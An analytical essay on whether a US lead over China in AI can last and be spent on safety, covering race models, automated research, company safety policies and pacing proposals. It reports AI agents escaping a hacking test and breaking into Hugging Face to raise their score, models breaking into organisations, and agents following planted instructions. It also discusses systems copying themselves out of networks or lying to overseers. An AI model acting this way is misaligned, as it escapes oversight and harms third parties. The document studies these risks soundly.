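In the remaining runs the gap grows, but more slowly. A head start here means a period in which the leader has extra advantages, not a model that is some months ahead. The length of that period barely affects whether the follower catches up, though it does affect how far the leader gets in twenty years.

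### Why the simulations favour the leader

Around 50% of Sytsma's runs end with a hundredfold difference in income, but much of that result follows from the range chosen for a single number, *a*. When *a* is negative, better AI helps its owner to improve AI, and the technology gap widens by itself. The range for *a* runs from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five in every eight runs include this kind of self-improvement. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a hundredfold income gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 (about 5%) reached that level, and in more than half of them the follower tended to catch up.

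The extreme value of −0.5 comes from research by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automated research would make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains unavailable to the follower. These assumptions give the leader an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year, but there is little evidence for the last one.

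The derivation also seems to confuse two kinds of growth. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 1 means that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. An extra growth rate of 0.5 would add 0.5 to the gap each year, but Sytsma uses it as the rate at which the gap itself compounds. Starting from a gap of 1 and ignoring every other effect, the leader's technology would be 33 times as good after five years if the growth is added to the gap, and nearly 200,000 times as good if the gap compounds. The most extreme results should therefore count for little.

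Still, the model shows that self-improvement isn't strictly necessary for a lasting lead, and why acting early could matter to the follower. Sytsma tests measures that together restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, they prevent a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 6% of those with it. The measures resemble America's controls on China, except that here the follower imposes them on the leader, so China would need similar power over American supply chains.

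None of this happens in half a year, and in the runs with self-improvement, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it, and leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance. If Fearon is right, it might not. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States hasn't been able to make it give them up.

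### How much of AI research is automated

Self-improvement is therefore the main reason to think that a short lead could become a lasting one. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, a developer six months ahead has software that is twice as efficient. If automated research cuts the doubling time to between one and two months, the same lead amounts to three to six doublings, which makes the leader's software 8 to 64 times as efficient. The follower may automate its own research six months later, but the leader will already have that advantage by then.

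The companies have published the most striking evidence that this is beginning. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and it has commercial reasons to report that its models are capable researchers.

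A share of the work is also not a measure of speed. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest. Research would then go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast

To make it three to six times as fast, AI would have to take over 67 to 83% of the work in this way. Even that might not be enough if researchers then had to wait for chips to finish experiments.

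OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting priorities. This claim, too, rests on OpenAI's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

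*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less impressive result from an independent test. Agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the companies' own descriptions of systems that are better at carrying out research than directing it.

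Faster research should eventually produce better models. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The index would not show an acceleration inside a company that had not yet released the results, and research automated in August could hardly have affected models on sale in September. Still, the steady rise suggests that the coding help researchers had been getting for more than a year had not changed the overall pace much, or had only made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

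A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. If that happens, the size of America's lead in 2028 will matter more than its size in 2026.

### Leaks and hidden models

A follower can catch up faster by stealing the leader's work than by doing its own research. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, cites reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. As of May 2025, Anthropic had only just claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-government attackers, and Chinese intelligence would be much harder to keep out. The American think tank CNAS, in turn, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer artificial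 general intelligence if China gets it first.

Stolen weights would give China the leader's current model, but not the chips to run it as widely. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. It would also have to steal again to get the next model, unless the stolen one helped it catch up in research. Theft could immediately end America's lead in model quality but still leave it ahead in the amount of research its AI systems could do.

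Distillation and open-weight releases also limit a lead, but only for models that outsiders can use. A company that keeps its best system for its own staff gives competitors no answers to copy and doesn't reveal how far ahead it is. If the leader's released models are six months ahead and it holds back each new one four months longer than the follower does, its true lead is ten months. Some of America's lead is probably hidden this way, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

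A company that holds its models back gives up sales that could pay for chips, and it learns less from how people use the system. In Sytsma's model, these losses weaken two of the mechanisms that make a lead grow. Secrecy is therefore most attractive to a company whose AI improves mainly through internal research. A company that depends on income from customers can't keep its best work hidden for long, unless investors or a government will pay instead.

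Keeping models secret would also make it harder for the follower to prepare. China can't tighten its air gaps against a hacking method it has never seen, and Danzig's "perishable" advantage would last longer if nobody knew about it. But a rival that can see a secret project's data centres but not its models may assume the worst.

### An advantage nobody controls

All these routes to dominance depend on the winner controlling its system. Brundage notes that developers are getting better at building systems that can identify what people want, but that it is harder to make the systems adopt this as their goal. A system with a different goal might copy itself out of the company's network so that nobody could interfere with it. Rendall and colleagues point out that such a system, rather than the country that built it, might end up at the top of the international order.

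The risk of losing control lowers the value of coming first, even if superintelligence would be decisive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence would be decisive and, independently, a 75% chance of keeping control of it. The government then has a 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 25% chance of losing control. The odds may be worse if, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a decisive system would also be harder to control.

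Supporters of a race can reply that control may be easy, or that a country could win with specialised systems that have no goals of their own. Specialised systems might well be safer, and they could be enough to find flaws in software or listen for submarines, but they are less likely to produce the sudden, broad acceleration that would make a six-month lead matter.

Control matters to the leading country even if its AI system appears obedient. Before ordering a disarming strike, a president would have to believe the system's forecast that the strike would work, and nobody could test that forecast without starting a war. The forecast could be false because the system was mistaken or, if it was disloyal, because it lied.

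## 2025 to mid-2026: competition, safety work and the pace of releases

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the leading AI companies did some of what the race models predict. They released AI models in quick succession, spent less time testing some of them, and made important safety promises depend on what competitors do. But they also copied safeguards from one another, and Anthropic kept its strongest model off the market for months. Most of the pressure to hurry came from other American companies, while China mattered more as an argument against laws that might have slowed all the companies down.

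### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Epoch counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

At least five of the 17 changes in the lead were probably a company replacing its own best model, because the website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies over a longer period. A company therefore kept the lead for about ten weeks or more on average. Some of the 17 changes may also be measurement error, because the best score rises by only about 2 points in seven weeks, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

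Competition probably isn't the only reason for the faster pace. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, says that reasoning methods let the company improve models with less new training than before. Even a company with no competitors might then release models more often.

A company with a short lead can lose it by delaying a release. If a company tested a finished model for six months before releasing it, the frontier would advance by about 7 points, roughly the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

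There is some evidence that DeepSeek led OpenAI to release models sooner. After R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive for its price and wrote, "We will pull up some releases", according to the technology site BGR. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that R1 had brought the date forward.

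OpenAI maintained that o3-mini came out on schedule, and the dates support this. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* notes that on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman had promised the model in about "a couple of weeks". It arrived exactly two weeks later, so DeepSeek can hardly have made much difference to that release. Altman may have had other products in mind, but he also had good reason to sound confident while investors were panicking.

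### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI, all of which are American.

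The sources also complained about how OpenAI tested its models. One way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to fine-tune it, or train it further, on relevant material. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released.

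OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation must account for part of the change, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Testers also knew far more about reasoning models when they got o3 than they had known about GPT-4. And a company does other work in the months before a release, so GPT-4's six months may not have been spent entirely on testing.

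But some important tests are hard to automate. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI updated a few days after the newspaper's report, requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower investigations, such as laboratory biology experiments or reviews by outside experts, take place when an internal safety group asks for them. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will later get a model to do. Testers with less time are likely to find less of what a model can do.

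Anthropic's experience suggests that rapid progress can make slow tests less informative even if nobody cuts them short. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were already available when the trial ended.

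Nobody has shown that shorter tests let a catastrophically dangerous model through in 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology or hacking. Models were probably close to posing such risks, though. A month later, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for some of its models, mainly to stop people from using them to make chemical or biological weapons.

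Some companies were also late in publishing model cards, which report what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 in April because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Without a card, outsiders could not check a company's tests when customers started using the model, although the company may have done the tests and not written them up.

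### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability in biology, hacking and AI research. At the High level, a model greatly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of risk, for example by helping an expert design a new biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards and, if a model reaches the Critical level, to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards are needed.

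In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that allows it to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model would endanger everyone, and that its own safeguards could then do less to reduce that danger.

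Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a competitor had no safeguards, even a little protection would meet the last condition. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had been met, and once one dangerous model is freely available, each additional one can seem to add little risk.

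The exception drew criticism (Fortune, 2025), including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. OpenAI must at least announce any change, so using the exception secretly would break its own policy.

The same update removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI must test for. OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, and it thinks persuasion does not qualify. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That explanation has nothing to do with competitors and may well be true.

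Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It had made the pledge in 2023, in the first policy of this kind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with promises that depend on competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect the global balance of power.

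| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
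| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although in the 2013 model, a close race leads to the most corner-cutting. When a lead typically lasts a few months at most, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up.

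Chinese companies could affect these promises without taking the lead. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", but a developer four to seven months behind might count. If so, one Chinese company with a strong model and weak safeguards could release Anthropic from both promises to delay.

Competition is only one reason Anthropic gives for the new policy. It found its capability thresholds too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed them. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic might also have been unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

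That last reason is persuasive because Anthropic would want to protect its models from Chinese spies even if it cared only about winning. Yet its new policy no longer commits it to reaching, on its own, the level of security needed to stop states from stealing its weights, and instead recommends that level for the whole industry. Cost and difficulty would explain this change, but a simple wish to get ahead of China wouldn't.

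The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic later broadened it. They add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

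Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now has to publish an assessment of its overall risks every three to six months. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

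Anthropic may also have a financial motive. It has since raised $65 billion and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and investors would be unlikely to welcome a promise to stop building the product even if there were no race.

### How much companies invest in safety

Companies publish little about the staff, money and computing power they devote to safety. The best-known commitment came in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Former employees told reporters that the team had never received the promised amount. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

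Better figures would still be hard to interpret, because some work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, can make the model both safer and more useful. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say whether competition has reduced the share of effort that goes into safety.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, mainly on what they publish about their policies and tests. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai got a D, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over AI that is at least as capable as people.

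The index rewards openness, so a company that tested carefully but published nothing would do badly. The Institute also campaigns against a race to superintelligence. The three companies with the highest grades are American, but Z.ai, a Chinese company, did as well as xAI and better than Meta.

### Chinese companies and open weights

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely as American ones to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

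DeepSeek reported its own safety tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper. It described R1 alone as about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as safer with the separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its service. Someone who downloads R1 can run it without that filter. CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests and compared DeepSeek's models with different American ones, so both results could be right.

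Chinese companies have made safety commitments, but mostly in general terms and as a group. Z.ai signed an international set of commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set drawn up by an industry association. Chinese law also requires companies to test public chatbots, but the official standards mainly cover forbidden content. Those rules give companies little reason to report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Moonshot's benchmark results for Kimi K3 included no such test.

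Chinese companies also have less money, fewer chips and a government with different priorities, so these gaps don't show that the race with America made them careless.

Weak safeguards matter more when a company releases a model's weights, as most leading Chinese developers do. OpenAI's framework lists three ways to stop malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use and blocking people who misuse it, and giving access only to trusted people. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer monitor users or choose who they are, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing. If someone finds a new danger, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies people already have.

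A developer therefore has to find any serious danger before an open-weight release, so it has a strong reason to take its time. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model for more safety tests, and Altman said that once the weights were out they "can't be pulled back". Moonshot had released the open-weight model Kimi K2 the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its model before people compared the two. OpenAI released its model in August.

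An unprotected open-weight model is also an obvious trigger for OpenAI's exception, because the added danger would be permanent. But developers in several countries release open weights, Meta and OpenAI among them.

### Precautions that companies kept or copied

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave up months of sales to the general public and limited access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It later added about 150 more organisations.

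However, Anthropic's own researchers could still use Mythos. The restrictions also made distillation harder, and Anthropic may have had too few chips to serve everyone. So the case is good evidence that companies don't always rush to sell their best model, but much weaker evidence of restraint in the race to superintelligence.

Companies have also copied one another's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first one in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that it modelled its safety reports partly on Anthropic's and its criteria for choosing risks partly on Meta's. Some companies have built filters like Anthropic's against requests about biological weapons.

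According to Anthropic, these filters and the accompanying security measures came at a reasonable cost. The promises it made conditional were about future measures that could be far more expensive or require it to stop. Competitors therefore seem willing to copy cheap precautions but unwilling to take expensive ones alone.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company subject to those laws can't stop publishing just because a competitor has.

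Some kinds of safety can also attract customers. A bank has a reason to pay more for an AI agent that won't leak its data or follow a hacker's instructions. It gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Competition for customers may therefore improve reliability while doing little to prevent catastrophes, whose victims would mostly be people who had never bought the product. Anthropic's reputation for safety hasn't stopped it from becoming one of the largest AI companies, although many customers probably choose its models because they are good at writing software.

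### Pressure from China or from American competitors

Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. A company that spends an extra three months on testing will therefore probably lose its lead to another American company, and Chinese companies would usually need longer to catch up. The people who told the Financial Times about shortened testing named only American competitors. In summer 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition on slowing AI development, which acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

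American companies can believe that the first to get ahead will stay ahead, even without a Chinese rival. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The frequent changes of lead suggest this hasn't happened yet, but a company that still expects it has a strong reason to hurry.

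DeepSeek showed that a cheap Chinese model can also put direct pressure on an American company, at least on what it says in public. Most of China's influence is less direct. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Common rules would allow American companies to take more time without losing ground to one another. But such rules are harder to pass because many companies and officials fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead.

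## July to December 2026: pauses, and whether a lead can be spent on safety

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, but their competitors did not.

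### What the companies paused

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outsiders, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
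| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI gave details of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press reported OpenAI's terms for ending the September pause, which leave the decision to OpenAI.

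La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed training in November to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to this work and fixed over 18,000 security flaws. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and may extend the training delay in January.

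These pauses were short compared with America's lead over China. Even if a six-week delay stopped all of a company's progress, it would set the company back only about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, at the usual rate of 14 points a year. But the median model keeps the lead for only about seven weeks, so the same delay could easily put Anthropic behind other American companies. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

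In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and its new policy does not require a delay when competitors are close. It delayed anyway, which the simplest race models would not predict. But the delay may have partly served its own interests, since tighter security and fewer releases also protect its lead from spies and distillers.

### The letter and the accord

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a petition by employees of American AI companies that summer, has more than 1,300 signatures. Its central request, quoted by Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, is for the government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

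Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, think the letter depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. They are unsure about the first two but want the government to start on measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to hire an outside auditor and to give their boards oversight. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI. It is "morally binding" but creates no new legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'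 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord's name is misleading, because the systems it covers already exist. On the day he signed it, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

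### A lead as a time budget

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies can use a lead over China to work on safety. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now he thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to fix weaknesses in companies' monitoring and security, align models, find out what happens inside them, and test them better.

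Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments may have to exempt them from competition law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

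The second step has a limit. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to use export controls and measures against distillation to make the lead "as large as possible".

By this rule, the United States does not yet have a large enough lead for the slowdown of one to two years that he hopes for. Its measured lead is about half a year, or perhaps nine months with unreleased models included. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic proposed in May, in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, would be just enough, with none left over.

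In the paper's first scenario, Washington has tightened controls on chips, disrupted distillation and sped up the adoption of AI at home and in allied countries. Democracies are well ahead in 2028 and set the rules. In the second, Washington has done none of this. Chinese companies have used American chips to catch up or move ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models to automate repression. Anthropic also fears that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. Neither scenario covers a large American lead to which China responds with sabotage or a crash programme. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The answer matters for anyone who plans to build the lead first and negotiate later.

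The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. America could do both if China slowed down even more. But at half speed, America's lead could grow by only half a month each month, even if Chinese progress stopped completely. America would therefore have to build most of its extra lead before slowing down.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

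At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a milder measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds but lacked matching safeguards. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

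A waiting period costs less than a pause of the same length, because people and older models keep working. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, then

time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

| How much faster research would be with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |
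| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore delays a company only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but the delay grows as AI contributes more. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company trained two such models a year and each would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait for each would set it back two months a year. At that rate, a 6.5-month lead over a follower that was not slowing down would last more than three years.

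The rule works only if regulators can tell which models count as new. A company could get around it by updating one model continuously, or by having people do the research themselves with advice from the new model.

### When the follower depends on the leader

Amodei's limit is based on the assumption that China would keep advancing at the same speed if America slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from American models and methods.

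Suppose that the follower is 6.5 months behind and that, until now, both sides have made one month of progress per month. The leader then slows to half speed. If the follower is independent, it gains half a month each month and closes the gap in

6.5 ÷ 0.5 = 13 months

Now suppose that half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and that this half slows down with the leader. The follower's speed falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It gains only a quarter of a month each month, so it needs

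6.5 ÷ 0.25 = 26 months

In general, if *v* is the leader's new speed and *d* is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader,

months until the follower catches up = gap ÷ ((1 − *d*) × (1 − *v*))

| Share that depends on the leader | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 13 | 6.5 |
| A quarter | 35 | 17 | 9 |
| Half | 52 | 26 | 13 |
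| Three quarters | 104 | 52 | 26 |

The last column also shows the total delay the leader can take, at any speed, without losing its lead. At half speed for 26 months, for example, it makes 13 months of progress and gains 13 months for safety work. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead applies when the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader. If half of it does, the leader can delay twice as long, which is enough for the shorter end of Amodei's year or two.

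### What would break the calculation

The most doubtful assumption is that copying supplies a fixed share of each month's progress. The Institute for Progress instead estimated that distillation takes 6.5 months off a 13-month gap. Suppose copying always adds those 6.5 months but cannot take the follower past the leader. With the leader at half speed, the follower would draw level after 13 months, just as an independent follower 6.5 months behind would. The copying follower would then stay level until its own work overtook the leader's after 26 months.

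Under that assumption, China would draw level after 13 months and overtake after 26. The leader would spend the months in between in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about. Blocking distillation would delay the tie but not the overtaking, because China's own work would continue at the same speed. American companies could also prolong their real lead by holding models back. ChinaTalk notes that if American companies waited six months longer before each release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

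Several other assumptions matter:

- All the leading American companies have to slow down. If Google carries on at full speed, Chinese companies can copy Google.
- The Institute's 13 months may be too long. If methods improve tenfold a year, the figure is 8.5, and China would overtake a half-speed leader after 17.
- China must not speed up. A national programme that brought its companies' chips together, or new access to American chips, would shorten all of these times.
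- Stolen weights or a stock of answers collected earlier could keep the follower moving after the leader had slowed down.
- If China automated AI research while America held back, its speed could rise far above one month per month.

How America slows down also matters. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving American developers' computing power would delay them once, by about three months. They would then progress as fast as before if computing power and methods kept growing at the same rates. ChinaTalk similarly argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect.

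Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, more computing power lets a country run more AI researchers, and more AI workers for its economy and armed forces. A country that pauses its research keeps its chips, so it could speed up again if China came close. By the earlier formula, a ninefold advantage in computing power equals a lead of almost ten months once both sides are running at full speed.

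Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its computing power when America couldn't, export controls might fail, or America might lose its lead by accident. The first is serious because if four American companies shared the ninefold advantage equally, each would have only about 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. Keeping the chips also doesn't help if the first to reach some level of AI wins immediately and permanently.

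### People who reject slowing down

Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. The dependence calculation does little to reassure people who hold this view, because if a small lead could decide everything, they would rather keep all of it.

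Other critics distrust the people who propose slowing down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules, so Anthropic would benefit. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. These are good reasons to limit the regulators' powers and exempt small developers from the rules, but they do not show that the present speed is safe.

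Qian makes a different objection, that no lead will ever feel large enough. People in Washington told her that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead America had to be, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that their view was "the larger, the better". One way to widen the lead is to speed up American AI through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to restrain.

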